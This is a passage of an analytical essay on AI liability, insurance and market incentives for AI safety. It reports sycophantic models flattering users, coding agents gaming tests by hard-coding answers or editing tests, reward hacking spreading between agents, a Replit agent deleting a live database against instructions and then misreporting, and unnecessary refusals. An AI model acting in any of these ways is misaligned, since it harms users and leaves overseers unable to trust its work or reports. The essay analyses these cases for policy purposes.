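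For these companies, the limit matters only in a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $13 million per life, the harm would be $13 trillion, and a developer worth $1 trillion would count at most a thirteenth of it. In the first section's example, the chance of failure that a developer accepts is inversely proportional to S, so this developer would accept 13 times the chance that society would want. Reducing the chance to the level society wants would cost only another $13 million a year. Real safety work might cost far more, but a developer that ignores most of the harm from a catastrophe could skip even cheap precautions.

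Trout thinks other problems affect large developers more than the risk of insolvency does. They are racing for a market that may have few winners, and their competitors benefit from any safety research they publish. They also share a reputation. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the whole nuclear industry faced a public backlash and stricter scrutiny. A similar AI accident would hurt every developer, so each gains if the others spend money to prevent one.

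### How insurance could reward safety

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect companies, charge safer ones less, refuse to cover those that don't meet a standard, or decline a claim if a company broke the policy's conditions. It can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of American car insurers, which funded crash-safety ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

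However, insurance can make a company more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. The effect depends on how much the insurer knows. The table below uses the earlier example of a company with assets of $50 million that could cause $200 million of harm. It assumes that victims can trace every failure, and that the insurer charges just enough to cover the average cost of claims.

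| Arrangement | Safety spending | Yearly chance of failure | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $3.5 million | 10% | None |
| Full cover, cheaper for safer companies | $10.4 million | 2.5% | $5 million |
| Full cover, same price however safe the company is | $0 | 20% | $40 million |
| Same price however safe, but the company pays the first $50 million | $3.5 million | 10% | $15 million |

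Full insurance from an insurer that can't judge safety doubles the chance of failure. Making the company pay the first $50 million of any loss brings that chance back down to what it was without insurance.

Even so, the insurance in the last row could do some good. Suppose the company's product earns $15 million a year. Without insurance, the company expects to spend $3.5 million on safety and an average of $5 million on claims, so it sells the product. The full cost to society, including harm that victims bear themselves, is $23.5 million. A $15 million premium raises the company's own cost to that amount, so it withdraws the product. Trout similarly argues that crude premiums that rise with a company's size or sales can discourage it from deploying risky products widely, even if they don't reward precautions.

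The company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would be paying $15 million a year to cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

### What insurers have done so far

Some insurers are removing AI coverage from ordinary business policies. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 general liability policies. The exclusions remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries "arising out of" generative AI. Several large insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones.

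An insurance exclusion for AI gives a deployer a reason to be careful, because it has to pay for its own AI accidents. But a small deployer may be unable to pay, and then the injured customer bears the loss. Exclusions also weaken the promises in contracts. A start-up might agree to cover a hospital's costs if its agent harms a patient, but if its insurance excludes AI, the promise is worth no more than the start-up's assets. Honigman, a law firm, therefore advises buyers to check that a supplier's policy covers AI claims rather than rely on a certificate of insurance.

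The basic difficulty is that insurers don't know what they are covering. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers don't know which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. They can't easily tell careful customers from careless ones, so they may exclude both.

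Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 standard, are developing dedicated AI insurance, but few companies have bought any so far. The largest developers can't get enough insurance. Trout reports that insurers have balked at covering the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

Insurers have started to ask companies for evidence of how they manage AI, including records of bias tests and procedures for human review, according to *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich. Halbreich warns that an insurer may treat a company's answers on its application as warranties and use them to refuse a claim. A company that promises human review therefore has a strong reason to keep doing it. But these documents, like an ISO/IEC 42001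 certificate, provide little evidence of how often the model misbehaves.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Policymakers once had similar hopes for insurance against hacking. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market, believing that insurers would identify the best security measures and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security would usually pay the same.

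Schwarcz and Wolff explain that thorough inspections were expensive, so cyber insurers relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Past claims were also a poor guide to future losses because hackers changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Some insurers may avoid collecting details about incidents because a victim's lawyers could use the records against the policyholder.

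Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance. Companies report few AI failures, new models make old data less useful, and safety is harder to inspect in an AI system than in an ordinary computer network. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

In reply, Trout points out that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication common. For AI, Trout recommends that insurers require customers to meet a strong safety standard and test systems by trying to make them misbehave. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from this approach,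 but completed the research before joining and without its funding.

Trout also argues that insurers can price rare disasters without much data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. But a reactor design can run for decades, while developers replace AI models far more often, so an insurer has less time to learn from near misses.

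The history of multi-factor authentication is better evidence that insurers can set minimum requirements than that they can price risk accurately. An insurer can check whether a deployer keeps activity logs, makes test files read-only and requires approval for large payments. Measuring a model's hidden tendency to deceive will be much harder, especially if the model behaves better during tests. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve deployers' ordinary precautions than the way developers train models.

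### Compulsory cover

Because a company has little reason to insure losses it could never pay, some proposals would make insurance compulsory. Trout's would require developers to insure only against catastrophes, leaving everyday accidents to ordinary insurance and the market. It would also stop developers from relying on a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive keeps the risk inside the corporate group, so no outside insurer has money at stake.

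Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would have a financial reason to check on the others, much as American nuclear operators do through their mutual. If developers refused, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a joint company.

A $20 billion policy would let victims of a start-up with assets of $500 million recover 40 times as much. It would add only 2% to what a developer worth $1 trillion could pay, so its main value there would be the inspections. With so few large developers, a mutual might also struggle to discipline any of them, and its members might agree on rules that suited them all. Compulsory insurance could also keep small competitors out of the market, although that would be a benefit if they could afford to operate only by leaving their victims to pay.

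For larger disasters, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would want higher interest from more dangerous developers, which would give developers a reason to become safer. The bond would need a clear definition of the disaster, which is easier to write for an earthquake than for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

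### Strict liability

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence, partly because courts in negligence cases will probably ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built such a powerful system at all. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would make the developer liable if an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, with lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

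Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model brings society $300 million in benefits a year and causes $100 million in unavoidable harm, while its developer earns $60 million. Under strict liability the developer would withdraw the model, although society gains a net $200 million a year from it. Weil thinks that if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, developers will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm.

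Ramakrishnan suggests a compromise. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, a victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. OpenAI could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, but Hugging Face wouldn't have to identify the exact precaution OpenAI missed. Neither this rule nor strict liability could make a developer pay more than it has.

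### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an article due to appear in 2027, Weil proposes a way around that limit. Courts would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident showed that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. The developer would pay for part of the catastrophic risk after each such accident, while it still had the money.

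Suppose 99 out of 100 incidents cause $5 million of harm and the other causes $10 billion. The average harm is about $105 million. A company with assets of $500 million could not pay most of the $10 billion, so it would expect to pay only about $10 million per incident on average. In the first section's example, it would then spend nothing on safety. If courts added $96 million to the damages for each $5 million near miss, the company would expect to pay the full $105 million on average. It would then spend $7.2 million a year on safety, which would cut the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 4.8%.

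A court would have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The award in this example is 19 times the victim's loss, and the US Supreme Court has said few awards of ten times the loss or more will be constitutional. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so legislatures would probably have to change the rules.

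Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them. Ramakrishnan considers this a general problem with liability, because society relies on developers to discover and disclose new dangers, and argues that no change to the liability rules can fully solve it. Ramakrishnan, like Schwarcz and Wolff, therefore wants regulation before harm occurs. Schwarcz and Wolff would start by requiring companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. If developers had to report every loss of control, they could still face damages for an incident, but hiding it would be a separate violation.

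## What business customers and consumers reward

A developer also loses money when customers leave, whether or not anyone sues. This lost business, R, arises only if customers notice a fault, dislike it and can go elsewhere. Suppose an app with a million subscribers at $240 a year develops a fault. If 20% of them notice it, half of those dislike it, and a tenth of that half cancel, the developer loses 10,000 subscribers and $2.4 million a year. But if the fault is that the app flatters users, it might also persuade 20,000 people to keep subscriptions they would otherwise have cancelled, and the developer would have a net gain of $2.4 million a year.

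### Who pays, and how easily they can leave

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in November that businesses and consumers each bring in half (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). At the start of the year, the split was about 60% consumer and 40% business, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). But Friar told shareholders in August that businesses brought in most of the revenue, so these shares are approximate.

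Anthropic's filing for its share offering divides revenue by billing method. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that 79% came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. Companies also buy subscriptions, so customer size is a better guide to the split between businesses and consumers. More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each over twelve months, totaling 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Nearly all the large customers must be businesses, and some of the small ones are too, so the business share is probably above 74%. PitchBook (2026) put it at 80% in June.

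A fault that drives away consumers threatens a much larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. Anthropic depends more on a few large buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $2.2 billion a year each on average. Losing one customer of that size would cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing about nine million Claude Pro subscribers.

Business customers can switch AI models quickly. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift tasks between them when a new release does a job better. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Most of those customers probably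 moved from an older Anthropic model, but they still had to adapt to the new one.

Contracts don't seem to keep many customers from leaving. On 30 September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for the previous three months. The figure may exclude contracts of a year or less, as accounting rules allow.

The filing also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is weak evidence that they are satisfied, because the figure would still be 880% if a fifth of them had left and the rest had increased their spending elevenfold.

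Consumers can cancel within a month, and many use free versions of several apps. When they leave an app, they mainly give up their habits and whatever it remembers about them. The company loses no subscription revenue when a free user leaves. But OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions, which makes free users' time more valuable to it. That gives it more reason to keep them happy, and possibly to let the model flatter them.

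### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, including one in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication.

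OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes each change looked good alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

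OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users; tests for deception and hallucination rarely blocked a release |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone |
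| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday and watched early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Most users therefore had the sycophantic model for three or four days.

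OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems such as deception block a launch even when user trials look good. The programmer Simon Willison compared the company's second explanation to a good report on a server outage (Willison (2025)). But an outage would have been much easier to detect, because error codes would have revealed it within minutes. In this case, users' ratings, the main automatic measure, made the problem look like an improvement.

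This episode is weak evidence that the consumer market corrects sycophancy within days, because the flattery was crude enough to become a joke and people could compare screenshots. OpenAI's stated reasons for acting include user feedback and internal signals, but not cancellations. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more flattering, it would probably have passed the same user trial, and few people would have complained.

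### Experiments on flattery

The result of OpenAI's trial fits earlier research. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A developer that trains a model on such comparisons will therefore tend to make it more agreeable, even without meaning to.

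*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on how sycophantic AI affects people's judgement. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more likely to challenge them. Those who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

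Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants discussed political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Chatbots that agreed made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while those that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the chatbots that agreed and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that disagreed were heavily biased.

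*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports a different result for factual questions. In its experiment, 100 people answered questions with help from either standard ChatGPT or a version instructed to agree with them. Those who had the sycophantic version trusted it less and relied on it less afterwards. They could check its answers, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a family argument has nothing to check its opinion against.

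The sessions were short, and people who say they would use a model again might not pay for it. They might also tire of flattery after a few months. But in personal advice, where flattery can do the most damage, the experiments suggest that R may be negative. Suppose a sycophantic model would cost its developer $50 million in expected legal payments, after allowing for the chance of detection, and earn it $30 million in extra subscriptions. S, the cost that the developer counts, is then $20 million. In the first section's example, a developer spends nothing on safety if S is $25 million or less, so this developer would do nothing about the flattery. Without the extra subscriptions, it would spend $3.5 million on safety.

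### The protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

OpenAI made its next major model, GPT-5, less sycophantic. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day.

Many users objected. Some described losing a friend, and others said that GPT-5 seemed cold or that they had built their work around the old model. Within days, OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

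OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. If 0.1% meant 800,000 people, and all of them paid $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year. The real loss was probably much smaller, since many would have stayed with a newer model.

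Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways customers can put pressure on a company, leaving and complaining. In April 2025, complaints led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less sycophantic within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, users who preferred it had little to gain by leaving, because no competitor could sell them the same model. They complained instead, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, though it had measured the model as more sycophantic than its replacement.

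Some protesters wanted something other than flattery. A novelist might have liked GPT-4o's prose, and someone with carefully tuned instructions might have wanted notice of the change. OpenAI's business customers had less to complain about in August because the company kept GPT-4o available through its API. Developers can avoid some of this conflict by separating warmth from agreement. For example, a chatbot can kindly tell someone who wants to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets to ask a doctor first.

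### Coding models that cheat on tests

A company that buys a coding model usually doesn't benefit from the model's faults. If an agent makes a billing test pass without fixing the billing function, the company pays for the agent's work, for the wrong bills and for a programmer to repair the code. Once the company finds out, R should be clearly positive.

Programmers notice unfinished code immediately, but they can miss code that cheats on a test because it looks finished. In late 2023 OpenAI acknowledged complaints that GPT-4 had become "lazy" because it left programming tasks unfinished and told users to fill in the rest. In January 2024 it released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to do this less.

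The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) describes cheating of this kind. After several failed attempts at a problem, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the exact values the tests expected, or changed the tests themselves. Programmers made similar complaints in public forums. When Anthropic released Claude 4 three months later, it advertised that the new models were 65% less likely to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks that made cheating easy. The Claude 4 system card reports that hard-coded answers fell by 67% for Claude Opus 4 and 69% for Claude Sonnet 4. A simple instruction not to cheat also worked much better on the new models than on the old one.

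OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that deception, such as the model claiming to have completed work it hadn't done, fell from 4.8% of responses with the earlier model o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. The estimate comes from conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, so the reduction benefited consumers as well.

Both companies measured their own models, and neither showed that complaints caused the improvement. Anthropic had noticed the cheating before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and might have worked on it even without complaints. But it mentioned the reduction in a product announcement because it thought customers would care. A developer is less likely to advertise that its chatbot disagrees with people more often.

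### Whether buyers use published cheating rates

Even a small difference in cheating rates should matter to a buyer. Suppose each cheat costs $50 to repair, and a company can choose between a model that cheats in 0.1% of tasks and one that cheats in 0.7%. The worse model would cost an extra 30 cents per task in repairs. A task that uses 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 30 cents on Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and 60 cents on its Opus 5.5. If the model that cheats more were cheaper by the same amount, the extra repairs would cancel the saving.

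It isn't clear that buyers choose models based on how often they cheat. Explanations of recent changes in the market mostly cite other factors. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to models that people disliked and to the data-retention terms of its Fable model. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a chief executive calls the risk of companies switching to cheaper models "existential". None of these sources mentions cheating rates. Cheating could still have contributed, since a customer who finds tampered tests may just say that the model is bad at coding.

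Buyers who look at published cheating rates may find them hard to compare, because two organisations could report different rates for the same agent if they used different rules or detectors. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, for example, counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because that model misses some cases.

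Cheating can also inflate the scores buyers already use. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they wouldn't have had in a realistic setting. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether a model can repair real software. A company that chose its model by that score might pay more for one that was better at finding the answers but no better at repairing software.

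### Buyers who check only whether the work passes

A buyer that looks only at passing tests may prefer a dishonest agent. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 repairs, and 50 of the repairs have a faulty test that no correct code can pass. Each agent correctly solves 855 of the other 950. The honest agent reports the 50 faulty tests, while the dishonest one cheats to pass 47 of them.

| | Honest agent | Dishonest agent |
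|---|---|---|
| Repairs that pass the tests | 855 | 902 |
| Correct repairs, plus faulty tests reported | 905 | 855 |

The dishonest agent appears to make 47 more successful repairs than the honest one but actually makes 50 fewer. If the buyer paid for each repair that passed, the dishonest agent's developer would also earn more, and the honest agent's developer would lose business because its agent was honest.

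The buyer's acceptance rule can change how agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

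Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's previous work. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase mainly to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents saw this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members saw an empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

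Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment that controlled what agents saw, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no cheat and 86% of the time when it held one accepted cheat. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, so much of its cheating did not depend on seeing an example.

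Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating less than a buyer might hope. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the next agent could still see code that passed in a rejected cheat.

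Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already accepted it. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%.

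The experiments were limited to programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating didn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are safer in general. Buyers should therefore test the exact model version in the team arrangement they plan to use.

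Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't easily target. A buyer could also start each task with a new agent that doesn't have the old record, and count a correct report of a faulty test as a success. These changes would cost little and would help the developer of an honest agent win the contract.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by the amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many companies' models. Vaid's study came out three months later, so those customers couldn't have known its results. OpenAI had also cut its prices, and OpenRouter warns that these rankings don't measure spending. The next few months could help test whether such evidence affects demand.

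### When customers punish caution

An unnecessary refusal is one of the easiest faults for users to notice. Someone who asks how to kill a process on their computer and gets a lecture about violence immediately knows something is wrong, and can try another app. When a refusal is justified, the person who asked doesn't see the harm it prevents, which would often have fallen on somebody else. Business customers and consumers therefore both push developers to refuse less, which is sometimes useful. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

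Consumers also object to caution about mental health. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful with vulnerable users, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. He said the company would relax the restrictions as its safeguards improved. A novelist's messages can resemble those of someone in danger, so stricter safeguards will frustrate some novelists, who are more likely to complain than the people the safeguards protect.

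Consumers may reward caution that doesn't limit what they can do with a product. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The refusal didn't take away anything the new users wanted Claude to do. But it put Anthropic's government business at risk, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists the dispute among the risks in its share filing.

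Business customers want different levels of caution. A bank may want its public chatbot to refuse anything that resembles investment advice, because the bank would be held responsible for a mistake. A security company needs a model that will examine malicious code, and will leave if the model keeps refusing. Anthropic can serve both by selling versions with different safeguards. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model, but only approved customers in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences can use Mythos. Checking customers individually is practical for a few thousand companies but much harder for a billion app users.

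Enforcing the rules also costs money, because a company loses revenue whenever it closes an account for a breach. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those breaches were dangerous.

An agent that stops and reports a faulty test is also being cautious, but a manager who sees only that the job is unfinished may treat the report as another refusal and switch to an agent that always finishes.

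## Which failures go unseen or unreported

A company may switch to an agent that always finishes its tasks and never learn that the agent cheats. Before the cheating can cost the developer anything, somebody has to notice a problem, recognise that the model caused it and tell the developer. Other customers will react only if the failure then becomes public. The chance of detection, d, which earlier examples took as given, depends on all four stages.

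### How the chances multiply

This hypothetical example follows one failure in each of three settings. A company's coding agent rewrites a failing test, a chatbot praises a user's dangerous decision, and an agent in a developer's own test interferes with a real website. Each percentage is the chance that a failure passes a stage, given that it passed the previous one.

| Stage | Business: tampered test | Consumer: dangerous praise | Developer's own test: real website |
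|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a problem | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| They recognise the model as the cause | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| The developer hears about it | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| It becomes public | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| **Developer knows** (first three multiplied) | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| **Public knows** (all four multiplied) | 2.1% | 0.5% | 9% |

After a private complaint, a developer may lose one customer and pay up to the liability cap, while publicity can lose it many customers. If we assume for simplicity that a developer loses nothing from a failure until it is public, d is the bottom row.

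If a public failure would cost the developer $500 million, a failure's expected cost in the enterprise case is 2.1% of that, or $10.5 million. At that level, the developer in the first section's example would spend nothing on safety. If customers published 60% of the failures they reported instead of 10%, the chance of detection would rise to 12.6% and the expected cost to $63 million. The developer would then spend $4.6 million on safety, cutting the yearly chance of failure from 20% to 7.9%. Better logs alone wouldn't get the developer to spend anything, because even if companies noticed every tampered test, the chance of detection would reach only 3.5%.

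One flaw usually harms more than one customer, which makes it more likely to be exposed. If it harms 100 companies and each has an independent 2.1% chance of exposing it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Common flaws therefore tend to surface eventually, although most of the people they harmed never find out and never make a claim. Rare flaws can stay hidden for years. The 88% estimate is probably too high, because the chances are not fully independent when users who all enjoy flattery all miss the same fault.

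### What businesses find and keep to themselves

Companies that use AI agents are well placed to notice failures. They often log what an agent did and employ programmers who can read the logs, and few managers will ignore a $30 million loss. They may still misidentify the cause. When a billing function breaks, the cause could be the model, the company's own instructions, an integrator's software or the employee who approved the change. A programmer might repair the code in an hour but need a day to prove that the model had tampered with a test. The company has little use for that proof unless it plans to make a claim.

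The standard contracts don't require customers to report a model's misbehaviour. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic must promptly report a compromised account, but feedback on the model itself is optional. Because of liability caps and disclaimers, a customer can recover little by complaining, and any improvement to the shared model would also help the customer's competitors.

The developer could look for failures itself, but it has promised to limit what it does with business customers' data. Under the May 2025 version of its agreement, OpenAI may use customers' inputs and outputs only as necessary to provide the service, follow the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It can't use them to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, and it must normally delete them within 30 days of the contract's end. Anthropic may not train on business customers' content and must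 treat it as confidential. Both companies can monitor for abuse, but that mostly means looking for customers who misuse the model, for example to write malware. A monitor built for that purpose may not detect a model deceiving an honest customer.

Some customers also ask for zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep their inputs and outputs after processing them. OpenAI has usually kept API data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. With zero data retention, the customer has the only full record of a failure, if it kept one. The developer also can't search past traffic for a fault it has just discovered. If it learned in October that its agent had been tampering with tests since July, it could warn customers to check their logs, but it couldn't count the cases.

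Banks and hospitals have good reason to want developers not to keep their data, since nobody can steal records from a developer that doesn't have them. As a compromise, the developer could automatically check each request while processing it and keep only a count of suspected violations. It would then know if the count doubled after an update.

A customer that does trace a failure to the model often has reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. A bank might break this clause by announcing that OpenAI's agent had corrupted its billing records. It could publish its own prompts and the model's answers, which it owns, but not the audit reports that OpenAI gave it in confidence. Either side can also claim lost profits for a breach of confidentiality, which the agreement allows for few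 other breaches.

Anthropic's standard terms have no similar ban, so dissatisfied customers can decide for themselves whether to speak out. The terms do help Anthropic publicise satisfied customers. They let Anthropic name a business as a customer unless it opts out, and they require the customer to consider in good faith any request for an executive's quote about why it uses the service.

Embarrassment probably keeps more companies quiet than these clauses do. A bank that admits its agent sent out wrong bills invites complaints from customers, questions from its regulator and ridicule from competitors. It also admits that its staff failed to supervise the agent. Telling the developer privately avoids all this and may still get the model fixed, but other customers won't know to check their own bills.

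### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented people to fill a database and covered up bugs with false results.

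Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. Within days he announced that Replit would separate live databases from development databases, and that it was working on a mode where users could plan with the agent without it changing their code.

This failure became public unusually easily. Missing data is hard to overlook, and the agent acknowledged the deletion in its messages. Lemkin had an audience, and he had little to be embarrassed about because he was running an experiment. A bank would probably have raised the problem privately with its account manager. The invented people are more typical of failures that go unseen, since a full database looks normal until someone checks the names.

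Most of the criticism fell on Replit, which builds its agent on models from other companies, including Anthropic. The separate databases protect Replit's customers whichever model the agent uses, but they don't protect customers of other coding products built on the same model. The publicity gave the model's developer much less reason to act than it gave Replit.

### What consumers' chats reveal

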